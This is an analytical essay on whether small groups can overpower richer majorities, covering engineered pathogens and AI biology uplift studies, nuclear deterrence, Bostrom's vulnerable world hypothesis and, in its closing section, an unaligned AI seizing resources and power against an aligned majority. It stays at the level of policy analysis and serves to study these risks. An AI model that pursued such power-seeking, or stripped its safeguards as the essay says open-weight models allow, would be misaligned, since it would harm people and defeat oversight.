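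The majority can prepare for this because the services that people can't live without are far fewer than the organisations a criminal might rob. It can give these services separate suppliers, test their backups and pay people to practise running them manually. In the United States, however, state and local bodies run much of this infrastructure, and Lohn counts much of it among the less well-defended targets. Some of the targets a small group would need to hit to cause a catastrophe might therefore be easy ones, although the group would have to disable many of them for weeks.

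Lohn adds that a cyberattack could in principle lead to disaster in almost any other field. An attacker would not need to disable computers for weeks if a brief intrusion gave them control of something more dangerous, such as nuclear weapons. This is a good reason to keep those weapons off the open internet.

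## Engineered pathogens

People who think a small group could overwhelm a far richer majority often use the example of an engineered pathogen, a virus or other disease-causing organism that someone alters or builds and then releases on purpose. They use it because a contagious disease copies itself, as WannaCry did, and because nobody has a vaccine ready for a new disease, whereas a patch against WannaCry already existed. As far as anyone knows, nobody has ever started an epidemic this way, so the evidence comes from natural epidemics, models, and tests of separate steps in the process.

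### Why the attack may be cheap

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that attackers have a large advantage in biology. Pathogens replicate quickly, so the harm grows before countermeasures can take effect, and defences against an engineered pathogen are slow and difficult to develop.

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), also holds that offence currently has the advantage in biology. It cites *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, a 2025 study by Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, summarises the five asymmetries that the study describes. Four of them favour the attacker:

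- A pathogen spreads exponentially, while a vaccine has to go through discovery, testing, approval, manufacture and distribution.
- Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while protecting a population costs billions.
- There are more than 1,500 known human pathogens, and the attacker needs only one and can choose where and when to release it.
- Attackers can fail and try again, while one failure by the defender could be a catastrophe.

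The fifth favours the defender, who has more money, better facilities and open access to science, while the attacker has to work in secret.

By this account, the RAND study judged which side each factor helps but did not measure how likely an attack with a given budget is to succeed. Even though four of the five factors favor one side, that side may not have the advantage, because the fifth could outweigh the rest. For example, a pathogen's ability to spread quickly doesn't help a group that can't make it.

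The investment ratio is hard to estimate from these costs. If an attack cost $500,000 and an adequate defence cost $5 billion, the ratio would be 10,000, far more than the 99 that a majority with 99% of the resources could match. But the $500,000 covers only making the pathogen. Even the cheapest successful attack would also require paying for skilled people, secrecy and failed attempts, and nobody knows the total cost. The $5 billion overstates what the majority spends against attackers, because vaccine factories and disease monitoring also protect it from natural epidemics.

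The number of pathogens matters less if one defence works against many of them. A vaccine usually protects against a single disease, but a filter that removes particles from the air works regardless of which virus they carry.

### The race in numbers

Suppose an attack infects 100 people and the number of infections doubles every 7 days. If I₀ is the number at the start and T is the doubling time, the number after t days is:

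I(t) = I₀ × 2^(t/T)

After 100 days there are about 2 million infections. If protective measures are in place from the beginning and lengthen the doubling time to 14 days, there are about 14,000, more than 99% fewer.

The number of people infected at the start matters much less than how quickly cases double. If cases double every week, an attacker who infects 1,000 people at the start instead of 100 is only 23 days ahead. Causing ten times the harm with drones takes roughly ten times as many drones, but with a contagious disease, the cheapest attack that infects a million people may cost little more than the cheapest one that infects a thousand.

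Exponential growth also makes some defences poor value. A country that doubles its hospital beds can cope with one more doubling of the epidemic, which takes a week. Slowing the spread is worth far more, but only if it begins early:

| Day on which the doubling time slows from 7 to 14 days | Infections after 100 days |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14,000 |
| 14 | 28,000 |
| 28 | 57,000 |
| 56 | 226,000 |
| Never | 2,000,000 |

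Every two weeks of delay doubles the final number. A modest defence already in place can therefore do more than a much larger one that starts two months later.

Slowing the spread this far may require preventing only a minority of transmissions. Suppose each infected person infects two others a week later, so new infections double every week. Preventing 29% of transmissions would reduce this to about 1.4 others per person, and new infections would double every two weeks. If the defence prevents half, each person infects one other and the number of new infections stops growing. Two independent measures that each prevent 30% leave 49% of transmissions, which is just low enough for the outbreak to shrink.

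Protecting most people can stop a pathogen, because it has to pass from person to person many times to spread widely. By contrast, one gap in the defence of a border or computer network can be enough for an attacker. Unprotected people who live close together can still have a large outbreak, however. A more contagious disease also needs a stronger defence. If each infected person would infect four others, the defence has to prevent three quarters of transmissions to stop the outbreak from growing.

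The formula doesn't account for growth slowing once many people have had the disease, or for frightened people staying at home without being told to. It also doesn't give the number of deaths, which depends on how lethal the pathogen is.

It also describes only one kind of attack. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) considers three scenarios. In the fast scenario, a lethal pathogen spreads rapidly between people, as in the example above. In the silent scenario, it infects much of the population before anyone has visible symptoms, so measures that depend on a warning start far too late. In the saturating scenario, it replicates and persists in the environment. People could then catch it without meeting anyone who is ill, so halving transmission between people might not stop it.

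### Does AI make it easier to build a pathogen?

These numbers matter only if an attacker has a pathogen. The worry is that AI could give people the expertise they lack.

AI models do very well on biology tests. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. On *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on tasks that need both biology and software skills, the leading models match or exceed human experts. AI can also help novices with this kind of work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it on one set of computer-based tasks.

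But a person can do well on all these tasks without ever having kept cells alive in a dish. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience.

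The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory and received safety training but no scientific instruction. They worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

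Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, the study's main measure, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI users did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but reached it among people who attended nearly every session. AI users were also more likely to reach each of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, except one.

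The researchers then pooled all the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced the novices' chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them. For the three central tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, which would raise a 6.6% chance of success to about 8.7%.

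So few people finished that the trial could have missed an important effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Still, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of AI users would succeed, and far fewer did. AI users became less confident during the trial that the models were helping them, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

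Participants also had an easier job than an attacker would, because they didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, hide their work or combine the tasks into one project. But the models were from mid-2025, and 40% of AI users never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to check. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The result seems to be good evidence that those models didn't turn ordinary students into capable virologists within eight weeks, but much weaker evidence about later models or more skilled users.

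### Plans, agents and company thresholds

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), Amazon tested a newer model, which it had developed itself. The test covered only written plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some of the 527 non-experts who wrote them had the model, and others had only ordinary internet search. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them, and found no material uplift for the biological ones. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans, so the result doesn't rule out a smaller benefit.

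Earlier studies disagree about how much AI helps. A RAND experiment with models from 2023 found no significant difference between biological attack plans written with and without AI, but it had only 15 teams. Bengio and colleagues describe a later Anthropic study in which AI without safeguards substantially helped people with tasks that stood in for the steps of acquiring a biological weapon. They conclude that the evidence that AI gives such help in the real world is mixed.

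AI agents that do the science themselves might matter more than chatbots that advise a novice, but they still have serious weaknesses. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), agents design experiments in simulations of real laboratories, and the strongest model averages below 50 out of 100. The most common experimental error by Claude Opus 5.5, a leading model, was accepting an explanation without running a test that could rule out the alternatives. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem with a microscope, where being able to answer questions didn't reliably make a model competent at the laboratory work.

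Specialised AI tools can also design biological molecules, and one model has designed a significantly modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. Designs often fail and need laboratory testing, so these tools probably help trained biologists more than novices. Many of the tools are easy to access. Bengio and colleagues report that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools in one survey had any safeguards.

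The companies that make general-purpose models set their own thresholds for biological risk and judge whether a model has crossed them. In 2025 OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as "High capability" and turned on extra safeguards as a precaution, though it acknowledged lacking definitive evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning under the company's framework.

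These are self-assessments, and outsiders have no easy way to check them. A company has a commercial reason to find its model safe, but it may prefer to add safeguards before there is proof of danger. Failing to rule out a risk is also much weaker evidence of danger than showing that a novice could use the model to make a weapon. The safeguards give some protection against malicious customers, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

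### Obstacles that AI may not remove

Sceptics emphasise tacit skill, the practical knowledge that people gain by doing a task and struggle to put into words. A beginner with only a written procedure may not recognise healthy cells or be able to work out which small mistake ruined a week's work. The low completion rates in the laboratory trial support this view.

Experts had expected growing cells to be hard for this reason, but in the same trial more than half of the novices without AI managed it. Automation could also replace some manual skill. In a real laboratory test for *ABC-Bench*, an AI model wrote instructions that a robot carried out successfully. A trained biologist already has much of the skill that a student lacks, so AI might only need to fill gaps in their specialist knowledge. The need for tacit skill therefore seems to protect well against untrained attackers, but less well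 against the smaller number of people with training.

Past failures are another reason for doubt. Aum Shinrikyo, a well-funded Japanese cult with several trained scientists, attempted biological attacks in the early 1990s that killed nobody, though it did kill people with a nerve agent. If a group with those resources couldn't kill anyone with a biological weapon, a few amateurs with a chatbot seem unlikely to.

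However, the cult was limited to the tools of its time and could not safely ask anyone outside the group for help. AI could give a similar group expert advice. A short record of failures also does not rule out a fairly high risk. If ten groups each had a 26% chance of success, all ten would still fail about 5% of the time.

In 2001 someone mailed letters containing a pathogen in the United States, killing five people. The FBI attributed the letters to a scientist at a US Army laboratory, but he died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the expertise and access that novices lack. The disease didn't spread from person to person, so the letters harmed only the people they exposed.

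A contagious pathogen also endangers its makers. It could infect them in the laboratory and, once released, kill their families and supporters. Most violent groups claim to fight for somebody, which gives them a strong reason not to start a pandemic.

The danger to attackers doesn't deter someone who wants everyone to die, as Wei Dai pointed out in reply to Tabarrok. Such people are probably rare, and few of them will have the necessary skills. The danger therefore makes an attempt less likely but doesn't limit the harm if someone makes one. An accident in a secret laboratory might expose the plot or start the epidemic early.

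### What each defence does to the ratio

The majority can lower the investment ratio by making a pathogen harder to obtain or an attack with it less harmful. Either way, the attacker needs more resources for the same result.

Companies that make DNA to order can check what a customer has asked for and who the customer is. This costs less than protecting a whole population because there are far fewer suppliers than people. It also makes an attack harder at a step that Bengio and colleagues consider important, since ordering DNA is probably the simplest route to a modified pathogen. However, if some suppliers don't check their orders, an attacker can go to them, so the last few suppliers to adopt screening may matter more than the many that adopt it earlier.

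Screening also weakens the claim that attackers can fail as often as they like, because each failed attempt may expose the plot.

Governments could restrict dangerous data as well as materials. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a proposal for tiered access, in which only legitimate scientists, not the general public, could use the datasets most open to misuse. But restrictions can slow useful research, including work on vaccines.

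**Early detection.** A monitoring system reduces infections only if people act on its warnings and start other defences sooner. In the example above, noticing the outbreak at 100 infections instead of 6,400 gains six weeks. If the response then lengthens the doubling time to 14 days, starting it six weeks earlier cuts the number of infections on day 100 to an eighth. The gain is largest for a silent pathogen, because doctors can't report patients who don't yet feel ill. Finding one requires routine testing, for instance of sewage, for genetic material that shouldn't be there.

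**Stockpiled protective equipment.** Good masks protect against many airborne pathogens, even before anyone has identified the one that is spreading. Airborne diseases deserve particular attention because clean water and sanitation have already greatly reduced infection by many other routes in rich countries. If reusable masks cost $20 each, a country could equip 50 million essential workers for $1 billion. That is far more than the attacker spends, but the masks last for years and can also protect people in later airborne outbreaks.

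A country that stockpiles masks also needs to distribute them within days and persuade people to wear them properly. Protecting essential workers first also keeps power, water and food supplies running while everyone else stays at home.

Ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light can reduce transmission inside buildings. Their great advantage is that they can run all the time, so they slow an outbreak from the first day, even before anyone detects it. They also reduce ordinary respiratory disease in normal years. Installing them in every building would be expensive, but partial coverage still helps because the benefit depends on the total number of transmissions prevented. Schools, offices and public transport would be sensible places to start. These measures would do much less against a pathogen that persists outdoors or spreads mainly within households that haven't installed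 them.

The first COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days to develop. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, wants to cut that to 100 days for a new disease. In *The Defender's Advantage*, the commentator aghuff treats faster vaccine development as part of a larger advantage for defenders, who can use the same advances in biology as attackers but can work openly and with far more money.

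That advantage is real, but 100 days is still a goal, and a vaccine protects nobody until factories have made it and people have received it. With infections doubling every 7 days, there would already be 2 million by day 100. Vaccines work best with measures that slow the spread, such as masks and air cleaning. Suppose the vaccine again takes 326 days. If the other measures prevent 29% of transmissions, infections double every 14 days and the formula gives about a billion by then. If they prevent 41%, infections double every 28 days and there are only about 320,000, so a moderate improvement in these measures could make up for a very slow vaccine.

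Drugs that work against many viruses would help because doctors could use them before a vaccine exists. AI could speed up the search for both drugs and vaccines. Defenders get most of the benefit only if they can also test, manufacture and distribute what AI designs, and these steps may not become much faster. In *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) expect AI to improve detection and crisis response, but also to enable more sophisticated weapons.

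Defences that slow an epidemic from the start, especially masks and cleaner air, seem to offer the best value because they don't depend on guessing which pathogen an attacker will choose. They could greatly reduce the harm from an attack without the majority having to develop a vaccine for every possible pathogen. But somebody has to pay for them before an attack, when their benefits are hardest to see.

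Preparation may also deter attacks, a view Axios attributes to RAND's researchers. An attacker who expects defences to contain a new disease has less reason to spend years making it, but this works only if the attacker knows about the defences and believes they will work.

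## Nuclear weapons, deterrence and the number of actors

Good defences may deter an attacker, but states with nuclear weapons have relied on deterrence without such defences. No country can protect its cities from a large nuclear attack, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. States that have these weapons fear retaliation, and almost nobody else can get the material to make one.

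### Why missile defence couldn't keep up

In the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were developing interceptors to shoot down nuclear missiles. Engineers then found ways to put several warheads on one missile and send each to a different target.

Putting several warheads on each missile greatly helps the attacker. Suppose an attacker launches 100 missiles with one warhead each, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping a warhead. If the defender fires two interceptors at each warhead, 200 in all, it can expect one warhead to get through and destroy a city. If each missile carries ten warheads, the defender faces 1,000 warheads and must fire three interceptors at each to keep the expected number getting through at one. It then needs 3,000 interceptors instead of 200, although the attacker has launched no more missiles.

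An extra warhead costs far less than another long-range missile, and cheap decoys make defence harder still. The defender could try to hit a missile before it releases its warheads, but would have only a few minutes after launch. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited their missile defences. The United States closed its only missile defence site in 1976, within months of completing it.

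A small group with a nuclear bomb probably wouldn't use a missile. It could hide the bomb in a truck or a ship, where missile interceptors can't stop it.

Van Evera nevertheless counts nuclear weapons as a huge advantage for the defence, because he is asking how hard states are to conquer. A state that can destroy an invader's cities is very hard to conquer, even if it can't protect its own.

### How retaliation protects states

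Deterrence requires that enough weapons survive a surprise attack to strike back. Submarines are good for this because they are hard to find. Suppose a state has ten missile submarines at sea and an attacker has an 80% chance of sinking each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only about an 11% chance of sinking all ten. A single survivor could destroy dozens of cities, so the attacker would need to be nearly certain of sinking each submarine.

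The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that nuclear strategists widely believe this ability to strike back made the Cold War more stable from the mid-1960s. Before then, American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis.

The submarines may not be independent, however, because a new way of tracking them could expose them all at once. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who said that the United States once knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were. He also cites research suggesting that better sensors, drones and AI now threaten deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals.

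Experts disagree about how close deterrence came to failing. Bostrom cites a 2013 estimate, based on a list of near misses, that the two superpowers had less than a 50% chance of avoiding nuclear war. Other scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the risk was always very low. If the chance of avoiding nuclear war during the 45 years of the Cold War was 50%, the risk averaged about 1.5% a year. At that rate, the chance of avoiding it for another century would be about 21%.

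Deterrence also works only on the people who control the weapons. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, the plotters held all three briefcases used to authorise a Soviet nuclear launch.

### Why so few actors have nuclear weapons

A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Nuclear weapons remain rare because these materials are very hard to produce and are subject to international controls. The physicist Michael Nielsen points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that the energy in a bomb is cheap. At about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity with the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost around $50,000. By contrast, the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars.

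Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no non-state group has ever had one. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get them. Threats of retaliation might not have deterred either group, but a lack of fissile material stopped both. Denying attackers this material works whatever their goals, even if they are willing to die.

Bostrom therefore argues against research that would let people enrich uranium with less energy or in smaller factories. In his view, slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for the loss of this barrier.

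### Can easier attack leave states better off?

Deterrence can be expensive even when it works. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, model two equal states that choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. A state that wins a war takes over the other and no longer needs an army. The attacker's chance of winning is:

p = m × a / (m × a + d)

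Here a is the attacker's arms, d is the defender's, and m is the offense-defense balance. If m is 3, the defender needs three times as many arms as the attacker for an even chance.

They find that the states' welfare falls and then rises as attack gets easier, and is lowest around the middle, where neither attack nor defence has much of an advantage. States do best when defence is much stronger, because a small army is then enough to deter an attack. As attack gets easier, they have to spend more on arms to stay at peace. Eventually they can't afford enough to deter each other, and they go to war.

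If attack becomes easier still, war becomes less costly. Extra arms make less difference, so states buy fewer of them. If both sides start with equal forces and m = 1, an attacker that adds 10% to its arms raises its chance of winning from 50% to 52.4%. With m = 9, the same addition raises it only from 90% to 90.8%. Wars also end sooner. In the model, a military operation ends in stalemate with probability 1/(m + 1), and the states then have to fight another, so a war takes 11 operations on average if m is 0.1, two if m is 1, and 1.1 if m is 10.

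Japan is one of Bressler and colleagues' historical examples. Warlords fought each other for more than a century, partly because none could conquer and hold much land. Then siege cannons and permanent armies made conquest easier, and three successive leaders united the country, which was largely peaceful from 1600 to 1868. Bressler and colleagues add that leaders have often expected a quick war and got a long one, and that states do better to unite by agreement.

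If war is so destructive that even certain victory is worse than peace, no state in the model attacks, however easy it is to win, and the U-shape disappears. Bressler and colleagues think nuclear weapons may make war that destructive for much of the world today, although effective missile defences could change that. Their model leaves out accidental war.

The result holds only for attackers with something to lose, so it offers little reassurance about a small group that wants everyone dead. War also helps the states in the long run only because one state remains and no longer has to arm, but a majority that defeats one hostile group still has to defend itself against the others.

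### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom asks what would have happened if building a nuclear bomb had required only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard discovers that nuclear weapons can be made from glass, metal and batteries. He would have wanted to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why. If the government had banned nuclear physics, people would have tried to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. No government could then have removed all the materials. Bostrom expects that people would have destroyed many cities, out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened. In his optimistic version, states would have responded with constant surveillance, police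 raids and executions on the spot. In the pessimistic one, society would have broken up into factions that fought civil wars with nuclear weapons.

Physics makes nuclear bombs hard to build, but nobody could have been sure of that before doing the research. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that some future technology will lack such a barrier. He proposes that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

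What Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition is roughly how the world works now. States can't reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a serious crime. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People also have a wide range of motives, so a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

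He describes four types of vulnerability:

- Type-1: mass destruction becomes so easy that individuals or small groups can cause it, as with the easy bombs.
- Type-2a: powerful actors have strong reasons to use a devastating weapon, for instance because whoever strikes first is safe from retaliation.
- Type-2b: a great many people each gain from doing a little harm, and the total is devastating, as with a much worse version of global warming.
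- Type-0: a technology has a hidden danger, and well-meaning people cause a disaster by accident.

Bostrom calls the threat from a small group with a dangerous capability a Type-1 vulnerability. An attack that does more harm can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to carry out. In Bostrom's example, five semi-skilled people could make one small nuclear bomb in a year, and most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could instead make a pathogen that killed billions, he thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years.

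Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true. He says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### How the risk grows with the number of actors

Suppose each actor able to cause a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, unless somebody stops it. If n actors decide independently, the chance of at least one attack is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n

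If each actor independently has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt is about 0.1% a year with 1,000 actors and about 63% with a million. If the authorities stop 99% of attempts, the chance that at least one of the million actors succeeds is about 1% a year, or about 39% over fifty years.

The results depend heavily on the one-in-a-million figure:

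| Chance that each actor attacks in a year | 1,000 actors | 1 million actors | 1 million actors, 99% of attempts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 63% | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | nearly 100% | 9.5% |

Having few actors doesn't keep the risk of war low if each is fairly likely to attack. If nine states each had a 0.1% chance of starting a nuclear war in a given year, the chance of at least one such war in fifty years would be 36%.

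Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose a million actors are harmless in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth year some crisis gives each of them a 10-in-a-million chance of attacking. Each actor's average yearly risk of attacking is the same as before, but the chance of at least one attack in a given year falls from 63% to about 10%. When the crisis does come, there are ten attacks on average. The majority is better off with this pattern if one attack is enough for a catastrophe, and worse off if it could survive one attack but not ten.

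Imitation would make things worse in both cases, because it raises the average number of successful attacks. Bostrom expects that after one nuclear attack on a city, more people would think of doing the same. Attackers could also copy a successful way of avoiding the police, so the share of attempts that the police stop might drop suddenly.

### How many people would do it?

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. He gives reasons for expecting such people to exist but doesn't measure how many there are, and the only groups he names are Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda. His figure is a share of people, not a yearly chance of attacking. If one capable person in a million would attack at some point in forty years, the average chance that a given capable person attacks in a given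 year is one in 40 million.

Airline pilots give a rough check, because each of them could kill many people. Official investigators attributed about five airliner crashes between 1994 and 2015 to a pilot's deliberate act, although other authorities disputed some of these findings. The best known is the Germanwings crash of 2015, which killed 150 people. If there were 200,000 airline pilots on average during those years, the rate was about one pilot in a million each year.

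The closeness to Bostrom's number is a coincidence. Some of these pilots may have wanted mainly to kill themselves, and far fewer people would probably choose to kill millions. But airlines screen their pilots, whereas nobody would screen the users of a technology that anyone could make at home. The true figure could easily be ten or a hundred times lower than one in a million, and a higher figure is hard to rule out.

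The number of capable actors is just as uncertain and may change faster. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) treat the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as the rate of attempts multiplied by their success rate and severity. They think AI that helps people plan attacks will probably increase both the rate of attempts and their success rate, partly by giving more people the necessary knowledge. Physical obstacles still limit the severity. They do not estimate the size of these effects.

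Practical skills can spread from war zones, and criminals can take up a new weapon quickly. Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022. Open-weight AI models could increase the number of capable actors even faster, since anyone with suitable hardware can copy the models.

### Bostrom's remedies

Bostrom considers several ways to protect a vulnerable world and finds most of them inadequate. Secrecy fails once other scientists make the same discovery, controls on materials fail if the materials are already widely available, and punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die.

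Changing people's motives wouldn't help much either. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. If one attacker is enough to devastate civilisation and there are thousands, halving their number makes no difference. It would help only if the number needed fell between the old total and the new one.

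That leaves two general remedies. The first is preventive policing good enough to stop almost every attempt. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI monitors the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. If this cost $140 per person a year, covering everyone would cost less than 1% of world income.

The other remedy is global governance strong enough to make every state cooperate. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to police its citizens would endanger everyone. States may also be the attackers. Better policing at home would not stop them and could even make wars worse.

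Bostrom argues that the world may have to build surveillance systems before it knows of a specific danger. Such a system would take years to build, but somebody might publish an easy method of mass destruction with only hours or days of warning.

### Objections to the hypothesis and the remedies

The most basic objection is that such a technology may not exist. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Nielsen uses the term Friendly World Hypothesis for the view that it is extremely unlikely that any technology will make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even without new controls.

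One argument for the friendly view is that if some simple process could destroy the world, it would already have happened by chance. Nielsen replies that combinations arise at random in nature, while a scientist who understands a process can search for the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium. Fire would be unknown there, but anyone who learned enough chemistry could start a fire that spread across the planet. The example shows that such a danger could stay hidden for a long time, but it isn't evidence that Earth has one.

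The remedies could also be disastrous. Bostrom admits that mass surveillance could help a dictatorship crush every rebellion, and that if a bad ideology took over a world government, people might never be able to replace it. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) cites Steven Feldstein's finding that even democracies with strong legal traditions often fail to protect rights when they use surveillance, and argues that a lasting oppressive regime would count as an existential catastrophe under a common definition. Surveillance would then replace a risk from many weak actors with one from a few very powerful ones.

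If the system wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each year, that would be 8 million innocent people a year. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would put 800,000 innocent people in prison. Harsh treatment on this scale might also create new attackers.

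Bostrom suggests building the system in advance but keeping most of it switched off, while acknowledging that this makes oppression more likely. He argues that a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one in a crisis. This is possible, but it assumes that whoever builds the system will still control it when the crisis comes. Technical safeguards might help. Bostrom describes a design in which several independent parties must agree before anyone can see the data, and Nielsen has sketched what he calls provably beneficial surveillance. Neither is anywhere near a working global system.

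The nuclear case suggests a less drastic approach than universal surveillance wherever an attack needs something scarce. Inspectors can monitor uranium enrichment plants without monitoring everyone who has studied physics. Bostrom recommends starting with similar measures in biology, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. He warns that these measures would cover only some of the dangers and might not work for long. But they restrict freedom far less than universal surveillance does. Universal surveillance becomes hard to avoid only if an attack is devastating, needs nothing scarce and leaves no time to build a defence.

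## One uncontrolled AI system against a majority of controlled ones

Bostrom's apocalyptic residual consists of people, but an AI system pursuing a goal nobody meant it to have could also threaten the majority. Researchers call such a system unaligned, and call a system aligned if it tries to do what its users want. Suppose that aligned systems and their users control 99% of the world's computers, money and factories, and that one unaligned system controls the other 1%.

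### The strategy-stealing argument

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) examines an argument that the majority would keep its 99%. An AI with almost any long-term goal first needs resources and power, because these help with nearly everything. The majority can gather the same things and decide later how to use them, even if it doesn't yet know what it wants the future to look like. Christiano calls such resources and power "flexible influence".

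If the majority divides into 99 groups, each starts with as many resources as the unaligned AI. If each group also follows a strategy as good as the AI's, each of the 100 contestants can expect 1% of the final influence, so the majority keeps 99% on average. It could do better if its groups worked together to shut the AI down.

The strategy-stealing assumption holds that whatever an unaligned AI could do to influence the long-run future, people with similar resources could do something analogous and gain about as much flexible influence. The name comes from a game theory proof that the second player in certain games can't have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could have used it.

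Replying to Wei Dai, Christiano explains that an aligned AI would use the same planning methods as the unaligned one and so arrive at an equally good plan, without anyone having to spy on the unaligned AI and imitate it. Keeping a plan secret therefore doesn't by itself prevent aligned AIs from matching it.

Christiano wanted to use the assumption as a premise in other arguments, such as a defence of some method of building AI. Wei Dai prefers to treat it as a goal to work towards. If it proves too hard to reach, he thinks people should try something else, such as getting governments to prevent anyone from building unaligned AI.

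### What the theorem proves

The mathematics comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, the players' shares always add up to 1, so one player can gain only if another loses. Taylor's games are also symmetric, which means that if two players swap actions, they swap shares.

Suppose one coalition has at least k times as many players as its opponent. It can form k teams of the opponent's size and have each team choose its actions independently, in the same way as the opponent does. By symmetry, all k + 1 teams expect the same share, so the opponent can expect at most:

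1 / (k + 1)

With k = 99, that is 1%.

The majority has to know something about how its opponent chooses actions. Taylor sees a difficulty because the best action in the real world depends on the actor's situation. A mining company can't adopt the plan of a company that owns data centres, for example. The majority would have to copy the opponent's method for turning a situation into a plan, and Taylor doesn't find it obvious how to do that. Spying is less of a problem than it seems because each of the 99 teams needs to keep only as much secret as the opponent does, although a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

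A majority can get less than its proportional share if it doesn't divide evenly into teams. In one game, five people each choose red or blue. Everyone who chose the more popular colour pays a dollar, and those who chose the other colour split the money. Two people who agree to choose different colours always beat the other three. If the three all choose blue, they lose three dollars in total, and if one switches to red, they still lose 50 cents in total. This disadvantage can matter when the sides are close in size, but hardly at all at 99 to 1.

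### Where the assumption can fail

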